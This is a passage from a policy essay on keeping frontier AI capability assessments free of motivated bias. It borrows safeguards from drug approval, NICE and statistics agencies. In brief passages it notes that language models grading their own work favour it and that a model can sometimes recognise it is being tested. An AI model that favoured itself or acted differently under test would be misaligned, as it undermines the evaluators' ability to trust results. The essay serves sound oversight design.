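Telling people to be neutral appears to do little. Just before some of the students made their predictions, Spamann reminded them to answer as neutral observers rather than advocates. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier explained the bias to participants in their lawsuit experiment, who then expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

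A more demanding exercise worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 in the ordinary pairs and $4,676 in the pairs who made the lists. Of the ordinary pairs, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of those who made the lists. With so few pairs the estimate is rough, and the true gap among pairs who make the lists could be anything from zero to about $17,000. But the exercise takes very little time. Before a team reports that 13 successes out of 20 is below the threshold, each member could write down every reason the score might be too low.

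Another approach is to divide the judgement into parts. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer that eliminated the bias by asking people for the separate probabilities in a calculation and then showing them the result. Suppose an assessor thinks, before the test, that there is a 20% chance that the invented model has the dangerous ability, and that a model would solve at least 13 tasks 60% of the time with the ability and 10% of the time without it. If the model solves 13, these estimates imply that the chance it has the ability is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%. An assessor who was about to write "probably not" would have to explain which of the three estimates was wrong.

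Disclosure is a more popular remedy, and Anthropic has suggested it for outside evaluators who hold shares in AI companies. But disclosing a stake does not remove it, and Cain describes many shortcomings of disclosure in a dissertation on conflicts of interest.

### When nobody has a stake

Assessors can disagree even when they have no stake in the answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The teams had nothing to gain from either answer, and they commented on one another's methods before finishing. Most found that referees were, but a sizeable minority found no statistically significant difference. The teams had made different, defensible choices about which statistical model to use and which other facts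 about the players to take into account. Neither their expertise nor their expectations explained the disagreement well.

A single independent panel would therefore avoid the company's bias, but its reading would still depend partly on luck. The spread among honest analyses also makes motivated interpretation easier, since a company that can choose among several may find one that suits it. Asking three or four teams to interpret the same results separately, and publishing all their answers, would show how much the determination depends on who makes it.

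### Blind analysis

In blind analysis, physicists hide the result from themselves until they have fixed their method, so that the answer they hope for doesn't guide their choices. They may add a secret number to the data, or cover up the part where a new particle would appear and develop their method on the rest. In a Fermilab experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, people outside the team kept the exact frequency of a clock secret. The team could look for errors for years but could not calculate its final answer until it agreed to learn the frequency.

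Under blind analysis, evaluators can repair faults found during a test at any time before they see the result, because they can't see whether a repair helps or hurts the model's score. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that pre-specification leaves no room for such repairs.

A company could run the invented hacking test in this way:

1. The assessors try out prompts and tools on practice tasks, then fix them along with the time limit and scoring rules.
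2. A custodian who does not report to anyone responsible for the release runs the 20 real tasks on the new model and on two older ones. The custodian removes the models' names and shuffles the transcripts.
3. Reviewers check all 20 tasks for leaked solutions and every transcript for technical faults. They decide what to exclude or run again without knowing which model made which attempt.
4. The interpreters write down what they will conclude from each possible score. With a threshold of 70% and a rule-out standard, nine successes or fewer would rule the ability out, 10 to 13 would leave it open, and 14 or more would mean that the model had reached the threshold. They also agree how to recalculate these limits if the reviewers exclude any tasks.
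5. The custodian reveals which transcripts belong to the new model.

Suppose the model in the earlier example solved 15 tasks. An engineer who knew this score removed four leaked tasks from the successes, which brought the model just under the threshold. Suppose a fifth task had also leaked, but the model failed it. The engineer had no reason to look into a failure, but reviewers who check every task will find all five. Removing them leaves 11 successes out of the 15 remaining tasks, or 73%, which is above the threshold.

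Blinding can fail if reviewers recognise the new model because it performs better than the others. The custodian must be able to end the blinding at once if a model looks dangerous, as OpenAI's early tests of Astra suggested in August. Blinding also doesn't correct a threshold or set of tasks that someone chose badly, or to suit their own interests, at the start.

### Models that grade models

AI models now mark many test answers, and they can be biased without having anything to gain. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people judged equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to separate bias from merit. Much of the preference was deserved, because the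 stronger models' answers were more often right, but models also tended to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong.

A model's bias towards its own work can skew a safety assessment in either direction. If the model overrates its own attempt at a hacking task, it looks more dangerous than it is, so the assessment errs on the side of caution. The same bias favours release when the model is judging whether its own behaviour was acceptable. A company can reduce the problem by using another developer's model as the grader and by having people mark a random sample of the same answers, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the readings.

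### Which remedy suits which job

| Remedy | Job it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random repeat measurements | Measuring | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Random assignment and central pay | Measuring; also interpreting, if outsiders do it | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Listing the weaknesses in one's own case | Interpreting | 49 pairs of students |
| Blind analysis | Interpreting, and choices such as which tasks to exclude | Established practice in physics |
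| Several separate analyses | Interpreting (shows the spread but does not remove bias) | 29 teams, one dataset |
| Reminders to be neutral | Interpreting | No detectable effect |

None of these studies tested who should set a threshold. In Gujarat, every plant faced the same legal limits throughout. Research on how professionals judge rules meant to restrain them provides some related evidence. After hearing objections to a hospital's conflict-of-interest policy, Loewenstein wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if the policy appeared to concern another field. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the resulting study found motivated bias, which was stronger among financial planners. Loewenstein still thought the professions should help draft their own policies.

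The effect of having a stake could be stronger or weaker at an AI company than in these experiments. Company staff have far more at stake than a student who could win a few dollars, and they work on a model for months rather than minutes. But they also work in groups, expect outsiders to read their conclusions, and may be afraid of releasing something dangerous. The law students had no such reason to resist their role. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical shows that people with a stake can reach an unwelcome conclusion.

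The Gujarat trial resembles the market for outside evaluators more than it resembles a company's own assessment team. The comparison with outside evaluators is still imperfect, because dozens of audit firms were available for random assignment, while few organisations can test a frontier model. An engineer could also settle what a plant was emitting by measuring it again, whereas rerunning a hacking test can confirm the score but not whether it amounts to "significant help". Duflo and colleagues cite a closer parallel to separation inside a company, a study of a credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The two teams were not assigned at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

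If developers published every score alongside its indicative threshold, outsiders could use one of the trial's methods without further cooperation from the companies, by checking whether unusually many scores fell just below their thresholds. Too few results are published for this today. A cluster could also have an innocent cause, such as a threshold set slightly above what current models can do, so someone would have to repeat the tests to find out, as in Gujarat.

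## What drug approval shows

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States designs, runs and pays for the trials on which approval depends. It can have billions of dollars at stake. Biogen thought annual sales of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab might peak at $18 billion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still leaves the measuring to the company. To protect patients, it expects the company to commit to an analysis in advance, repeats that analysis on individual patients' data, and applies a standard that Congress wrote.

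### From trial plan to approval

Before a major trial begins, the company writes down which outcome will count as success, called the endpoint, and how it will analyse the results. In an Alzheimer's trial, the endpoint might be how quickly patients decline on a scale of memory and daily functioning. FDA staff comment on the plan, and the company can ask them to agree to it in writing. A written agreement makes it harder for the company to switch to a more favourable endpoint later and for the agency to reject a design it has accepted.

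During the trial, the patients, their doctors and the company usually don't know who is receiving the drug. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee does know. It reviews the interim results and can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is doing harm, because it is clearly working, or because the trial has little chance of success. The company normally pays the committee's members, so they are less independent than the centrally paid auditors in Gujarat.

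The company then sends the FDA its results, including data on each patient. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis, and physicians and other specialists review the rest of the application. In difficult cases the agency may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA writes the committee's questions and does not have to follow its votes. A senior FDA official decides whether to approve the drug.

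For ordinary approval, the law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Accelerated approval, which is for serious diseases with few good treatments, requires less. The company may instead show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumour size, if the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. It must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. According to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely" precisely.

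### How sponsors' trials turn out

A large body of research compares trials that companies paid for with trials that they did not. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this research for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Their review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier edition found industry-sponsored studies more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that it was beneficial.

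*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies tend to pay for a large trial only when earlier ones went well, and successful trials attract more citations. Who analysed the data made little difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials with only industry analysts and 87% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

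A study of animal experiments separates measurement from interpretation more clearly. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored studies measured smaller benefits from these cholesterol drugs than other studies did. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 others. These numbers are small, so the difference in conclusions could be chance. If it is real, the bias entered when someone interpreted the measurements.

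### Heart trials before and after registration

Trial registration makes pre-specification public. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers record a trial's primary outcome. Many leading medical journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

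Registration could have this effect because a trial measures many outcomes. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A researcher who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results can present that one. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones.

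Industry money does not explain the fall. Companies helped fund or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those 23 still found no benefit. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain an interested party without excluding it, although a public institute was in charge, not the companies.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute was also taking a more direct part in its trials. Their tables suggest two more reasons for caution. At least 12 of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, so they must have registered partway through. Many of the earlier successes were on outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. But the choice of outcomes doesn't explain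 the whole fall, because among trials whose primary outcome was death or an illness such as a stroke, roughly half found a benefit before 2000 and only one of 21 did afterwards.

### Aducanumab: two failed trials and a working group

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen began two large, identical trials in 2015 to test whether the drug also slowed patients' decline. On 21 March 2019 it stopped both, because the independent monitoring committee's futility analysis indicated that neither was likely to succeed.

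After more data arrived following that decision, one trial was positive and the other was still negative. Biogen said the results differed because patients in the negative trial had received less of the drug. The company had raised the maximum dose for some patients midway through, and those who got the most aducanumab in the negative trial seemed to do as well as patients in the positive one, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The explanation might have been true, but Biogen had found the pattern by searching the results of a failed trial.

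The main source for what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two House committees who spent 18 months on the case. (Aduhelm was aducanumab's brand name.) At a conference in May 2019, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. In June the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The full number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record.

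The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer concluded that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. Around October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, the group stopped inviting them.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020. The FDA planned a meeting of outside advisers for November, and its neuroscience office wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen instead of a separate one. The two exchanged drafts for weeks, and at one point the FDA asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section. The FDA's statisticians learned of the document two or three days before their comments were due.

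### The advisers' vote and the change of standard

Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, dissented in writing. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* quotes his finding of "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing". He did not present his critique at the meeting, which annoyed several of the advisers. The Washington Post reported that one adviser, the biostatistician Scott Emerson, called the FDA "terrifically one-sided".

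Eleven advisers voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial strong evidence on its own? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Does the drug affect amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is the positive trial primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA reviewers then began rebutting the advisers, partly with data on two other experimental drugs, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. The agency seriously considered accelerated approval only after that. This route would require Biogen to show that the drug reduced amyloid, but not that it benefited patients. Dunn had told the advisers the previous November that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way,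 and the agency's guidance at the time stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so.

Within three weeks the FDA told Biogen about the new basis for approval, and on 7 June it approved the drug. It had not asked the outside advisers or the internal council about accelerated approval. The head of the statistics office still opposed any approval. Three of the outside advisers resigned.

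The FDA had a serious argument. It told the House committees that it had relied on results for three drugs, some of which were not available when its advisers met, and that these results linked removing amyloid to slower decline. Later evidence partly supports this. A confirmatory trial verified the benefit of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, and a third such drug received ordinary approval in 2024. But neither the trial nor the approval shows that aducanumab worked. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, so that question will probably remain open. If the new results were good enough to justify a different standard, the FDA could also have shown them to its advisers.

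The FDA's internal review found no evidence that the agency's early contacts with Biogen had been inappropriate, but it concluded eight days before the approval that the joint document was a mistake. HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen cited the first finding in its defence, while the FDA said it was already making changes.

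Several of the safeguards produced warnings, as intended. The company had named its endpoint, the statisticians noticed the departure from it, and the advisers agreed with them. The failure lay with the officials who received these warnings. They had no shares in Biogen, but they had spent a year working on its data and helping to write its case, and the law students in Spamann's experiment became biased after much less. They also wanted to help patients who had almost no treatments. When the evidence did not meet one standard, they chose an easier one, having already seen the results. An outside evaluator that works closely with an AI company's assessors, as the FDA did with Biogen, could become similarly sympathetic to the company.

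### Officials who overrule their reviewers

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The surrogate endpoint was the production of dystrophin, a protein that these patients lack. The review team concluded that the increase was too small to make a benefit reasonably likely, and outside advisers agreed by eight votes to six. The director of the FDA's drug centre approved it anyway, partly because the company might otherwise run out of money to study this drug and similar ones, which may be a good reason to want a drug on the market but is not evidence that it works.

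The head of the office that had led the review filed a formal dispute, and the FDA commissioner sided with the director. The agency then followed this precedent between 2019 and 2021, approving three more drugs for the disease based on the same surrogate endpoint and similar effects. A reviewer of one of these drugs did not think it clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due to finish in 2021 but had not produced evidence of a benefit when HHS OIG reported in January 2025.

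Such cases appear to be uncommon. The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns of this kind in three, even though it had picked ten of them because people had criticised them. It recommended that the FDA define when its new council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA therefore still has largely free choice over whether a controversial application goes to the council.

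Officials can also overrule their staff to be stricter. On 3 February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump* reports that Vinay Prasad, head of the FDA's vaccine centre, signed the letter himself, which a deputy would normally have done. CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application* cites a report that Prasad had overruled career scientists who were ready to start the review. The health department disputed this and described a "diverse set of conclusions" among staff.

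The FDA objected to the vaccine Moderna had used for comparison, which it considered inferior for older people. But CIDRAP's opinion article *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* reports that the agency had discussed that choice with Moderna earlier and asked for extra analyses, which the company supplied. The agency reversed itself about two weeks later (Neergaard 2026, *FDA backtracks and agrees to review Moderna mRNA flu vaccine*). If the regulator can reject a design after the trial is over, pre-specification constrains only the company, and companies have less reason to discuss their plans openly.

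The agency's leadership has also changed often. The head of the drug centre resigned in November 2025 and the commissioner, Marty Makary, in May 2026. His acting successor's resignation took effect on 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A fast-review scheme that Makary launched appears to have ended quietly (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). This turnover does not change the legal standard for approval, but it changes who decides what "substantial" means. A law that let a cabinet secretary suspend AI models would also depend on which officials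 applied it.

### NICE keeps the threshold separate

In England, after a regulator has found that a drug is safe and works, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether it is worth its price to the National Health Service. The drug's maker usually submits the evidence and an economic model. A group of outside academics under contract to the health service examines both and reports the weaknesses they find. An independent committee then decides what to believe and compares the result with a threshold that applies to drugs in general.

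NICE expresses the threshold as a cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more than the existing treatment. The maker assumes that the benefit lasts and estimates a gain of 1.2 QALYs, or £25,000 per QALY. The academics think the benefit fades and estimate 0.8 QALYs, or £37,500 per QALY. If the limit were £30,000 (an invented figure), the NHS would pay for the drug on the maker's assumption but not on the academics'. The committee has to choose between the assumptions, but it can't quietly change the limit to help the drug.

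The academics' check is valuable because drug makers know the threshold when they build their cost-effectiveness models. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of economic studies, found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's statin. In an exploratory analysis, the sponsored studies were also more likely to put the cost below $50,000, a common American limit. The pattern resembles the pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just inside the legal limit, although companies may just have paid for studies of the most cost-effective uses.

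In 2025 the British government agreed to raise NICE's threshold range from 2026 as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs. It also proposed giving ministers the power to direct NICE on the threshold, which NICE had set for itself. Drug companies had lobbied for an increase for years. Many health economists thought the old threshold was already too high, because the NHS could improve health more by spending the money elsewhere.

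The change shows that moving a threshold away from the assessors does not protect it from interested parties, who can lobby ministers instead. There is still a good case for letting an elected government decide how much the NHS should pay for a year of healthy life, even under pressure. The government changed a general rule in public, and everyone could see that the scientific evidence had not changed. For aducanumab, FDA officials changed the standard for a single product after seeing its results, and outsiders needed a congressional investigation to find out how.

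| Job | US drug approval | NICE | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Company, with comments from the FDA | Company, for most of the evidence | Company |
| Measuring | Company | Company | Company, sometimes with outsiders |
| Checking the measurements | FDA statisticians | Outside academics | Outsiders, if the company invites them |
| Interpreting | FDA officials, with advice | Independent committee | Company |
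| Setting the threshold | Congress in words; FDA in practice | NICE, increasingly the government | Company |

### What the safeguards cost

Drug approval is slow. Aducanumab's trials ran for three and a half years before Biogen stopped them, and the FDA took another eleven months to decide on the application. OpenAI assessed Astra in less than four weeks. Delay harms patients whom a good drug would have helped, which is why Congress and the FDA allow accelerated approval. The FDA's drug centre used it for 307 drugs between 1992 and 2023.

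The checks also depend on skilled staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency lost many employees in 2025 and had more than 1,000 open positions in November 2026, with consequences for drug companies as well as the agency. An AI regulator would hire from a much smaller pool of candidates.

Approving drugs before confirming their benefit saves time, but the confirmatory trials often run late. An earlier report by the inspector general found that more than a third of the accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the trials' planned completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021. Reversing an approval is also slow. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of a drug to prevent premature birth found no benefit. The drug's maker contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not complete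 it until April 2023, twelve years after approving the drug.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug trials count patients, and their best endpoints, such as stroke, keep much the same meaning for decades. Hacking tests go out of date much faster, so an AI company would have to pre-specify a rule for replacing them as well. A model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Nobody can run a confirmatory trial to find out whether a model causes catastrophes.

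Drug companies and AI companies also have opposite incentives. Careless measurement usually hurts a drug company, which has to show that its product does something, but it usually helps an AI company, which would rather find that its model can't do something. The nearest medical equivalent is a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a treatment is not meaningfully worse than another. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 very large trials. Only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, but 15 of the 17 designed to show non-inferiority succeeded. Researchers may choose this design when they already expect two treatments to perform alike, so the contrast doesn't prove bias, but it does suggest that non-inferiority is easier to show than superiority.

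Statisticians' remedy is to set in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, then require the data to rule out anything larger. The method would particularly suit one kind of AI test that, like a drug trial, counts outcomes among people. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, a company can randomly give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then record how many in each group complete a harmless substitute task.

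Suppose 100 volunteers work without the model and 20% succeed, while 25% of another 100 succeed with it. A company could truthfully report that the difference was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points. If a regulator had set the largest tolerable increase at 10 points, the company could not rule out a larger increase. With the same success rates, it would need about 540 volunteers in each group to do so.

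## What statistics agencies show

Voters and investors judge governments partly by inflation and unemployment figures that government employees produce. Ministers would benefit from delaying a bad figure, seeing it early or adjusting the method behind it. Many democracies have rules to prevent this. The rules protect measurement, the stage that drug regulators leave to the company.

### American rules for releasing a statistic

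In 1971 critics attacked the Nixon administration for how it described new unemployment figures. Congress began holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, as OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 4* recounts. Directive No. 3 now covers 36 economic indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

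The 1985 version of OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* requires an agency to publish the dates and times of the next year's reports before the year begins. The agency may change them only for special, unforeseen reasons, which it must explain. This makes it hard to hold back a bad jobs figure until after an election.

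The directive also limits early access. The president gets the figures as soon as they are ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The agency may show them to others under embargo, but no more than 30 minutes before publication.

The agency describes the data without discussing policy. Other executive branch officials originally had to wait at least an hour after publication before commenting, which gave the public time to read a neutral account first. In 2019 a group of statistics users argued in COPAFS's *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172* that the delay mattered more than ever, because politicians could now reach the public without going through the press. OMB changed the waiting time in its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024).

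An agency must announce a change in how it produces a monthly or quarterly figure at least three reports before the change takes effect, then describe the impact in the first report affected. If revisions to its early estimates are consistently in the same direction, the agency must correct the bias. It evaluates each indicator every three years, and OMB reviews the evaluation.

Directive No. 1 made statistics agencies responsible for being relevant and timely, credible and accurate, objective, and trustworthy with confidential answers. Congress later wrote these four responsibilities into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*.

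OMB (2024) then turned them into a detailed rule. Under the rule, a statistical agency chooses its own methods and decides what to publish and when. Its parent department must let it publish without outside clearance of the content, and must request its budget separately. The rule also requires "functional separation" from policymaking and law enforcement, but defines this narrowly to mean that the agency alone decides who may see its confidential data. Parent departments have until 10 December 2026 to change any policies that conflict with the rule.

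### Britain's producer and regulator

The UK Parliament's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* put the producer and the regulator of statistics in one body, now called the UK Statistics Authority, but gave them different heads. The National Statistician runs production, and the Head of Assessment advises on whether the Authority's own statistics meet its code of practice. Neither may take part in the other's task. The board's non-executive members, not the National Statistician, appoint the Head of Assessment. The regulator's head now reports directly to the Authority's chair, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Relationship with the rest of the Authority*.

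An AI company could copy this arrangement without hiring an outside body. But in 2019 a committee of MPs, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC), concluded that doing both jobs had compromised the Authority. *Restructure body tasked with protecting statistics for public good, urges Committee* reports that PACAC recommended splitting the Authority in two. The government has not done so.

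The 2007 Act also leaves ministers some influence, because they set the rules on their own early access to official statistics, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains. The Authority once asked for this access to be cut from 24 hours to three, and its chairman complained of "too many dark hours during which no-one can see what is happening", according to Research Live's *Stats Authority calls for cut to ministers’ early access to official figures*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the Authority's statistics-producing arm, ended ministers' routine early access to its figures in 2017.

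The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, can also veto some changes to the retail prices index, an old inflation measure that determines payments on certain government bonds. The veto applies if the Bank of England finds that a fundamental change would seriously harm holders of particular bonds. In 2020 the Chancellor refused to let the Authority correct the index before 2030, although the correction would have reduced the government's interest bill. The veto protected investors as intended, but it also kept in use a measure that its producer considered poor.

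### How Britain divides the work on inflation

The ONS collects prices and publishes the consumer prices index every month. The Treasury sets the target, a 2% annual rise in that index. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee interprets the data and sets interest rates.

The ONS has no say in the inflation target and gains nothing from reporting a low inflation figure. The Treasury might prefer a looser target before an election, but the change would be public, as a change to NICE's threshold for drugs would be. The Monetary Policy Committee can't change the figure or the target.

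The committee still has plenty to interpret. If the ONS reports inflation of 3.4%, the committee must judge how much of it comes from a single jump in energy prices, which will drop out of the annual rate after a year, and how much from rising wages, which could keep inflation high. Members often disagree, and the Bank publishes their votes.

If inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and what trade-offs the committee has considered. The governor writes again if inflation is still more than one point from the target three months later. The first letter came in April 2007, after the ONS reported inflation of 3.1%.

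The governor must write a letter at 3.1% but doesn't have to at 3.0%, so it takes no judgement to tell when one is due. The governor only has to explain, but can't avoid doing so by interpreting the evidence differently, whereas Anthropic's two officers could avoid an outside review that way.

The letters did not stop inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022. The committee had expected a smaller and more temporary rise. Its members both interpret the data and decide what to do, so they may be slow to accept evidence that an earlier decision was wrong. But an honest forecasting error could explain the mistake equally well. Either way, the ONS figures showed the mistake within months, and the committee could not change them.

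### Counterparts for a capability threshold

Most of these rules have a fairly direct counterpart in AI testing.

| Rule for statistics | Counterpart for a capability threshold |
|---|---|
| Publish release dates in advance | Before testing begins, set a deadline for the determination, and publish it whatever it says |
| Limit early access | Give results to security staff at once, but to product and sales staff only when final |
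| Make officials wait before commenting | Publish the assessors' report before the company's launch announcement |
| Keep policy out of the statistical report | Report what the model can do, without arguing for or against release |
| Announce changes of method | Announce new tests, scoring rules and indicative thresholds before testing the next model |
| Correct revisions that lean one way | Record the direction of every correction and investigate a pattern |
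| Let the agency control confidential data | Let only the assessors see the test tasks, so that developers can't train on them |
| Separate the producer from the regulator | Have people who do not run the tests check whether they are any good |

OpenAI's framework allows the company to postpone a formal finding until its safeguards are ready. A deadline would prevent this. Assessors who had not reached a conclusion by then would have to report that they could not rule the capability out.

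Statistics agencies' rules on early access would need the most adaptation for frontier AI. An unpublished unemployment figure rarely endangers anyone, but a model that can break into hardened systems may need stronger security the same night, as OpenAI decided in August. The people responsible for security therefore need the results before the final report is finished.

The rule on changes of method would still let a company correct a bad threshold. Suppose the assessors in the hypothetical hacking test decide that 70% is too low and raise the threshold to 85%. They announce the change, give their reasons, and apply the new threshold only to models they have not yet tested. A model that has already solved 15 of 20 tasks, or 75%, stays on record as having reached the threshold. Google's clause on alert thresholds, by contrast, lets the company raise a threshold in response to the result that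 crossed it.

### Argentina and Greece

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. Official inflation then stayed far below independent estimates for years. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected online supermarket prices from October 2007 to March 2011 and found an inflation rate nearly three times the official one. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the same method gave results close to the official figures, so the method probably did not cause the gap in Argentina.

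Argentina's government benefited from a low inflation figure because it owed payments on inflation-linked bonds. It fined private economists who published higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress then published an average of private estimates themselves. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data, and a new government rebuilt the index in 2016.

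Cavallo could expose the problem because anyone can look up the price of milk. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model without the company's permission, so a similar gap between the company's results and the truth could go unnoticed until release. Even after release, outsiders can often test only the version with safeguards, which may refuse the tasks they want to test it on.

In Greece, the official who produced the deficit figures was personally at risk. Earlier Greek governments had understated their deficits. Andreas Georgiou became head of a new statistics authority in 2010 and revised the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of national output. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit.

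The courts eventually dropped that charge, but in 2017 a court convicted Georgiou of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by the authority's board. He received a suspended two-year sentence, and Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018. European statistical principles make the head of the office responsible for such decisions so that figures are not put to a vote.

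Georgiou had left office in 2015, so a secure term would not have protected him from what followed. AI assessors may also need protection after they leave. For example, a company could sue a former assessor for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or withhold shares the assessor expected to receive. An assessor who fears this has a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding even if nobody can dismiss them for it.

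### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau had just reported weak job growth and large downward revisions for the two previous months. Trump accused her of manipulating the report but gave no evidence.

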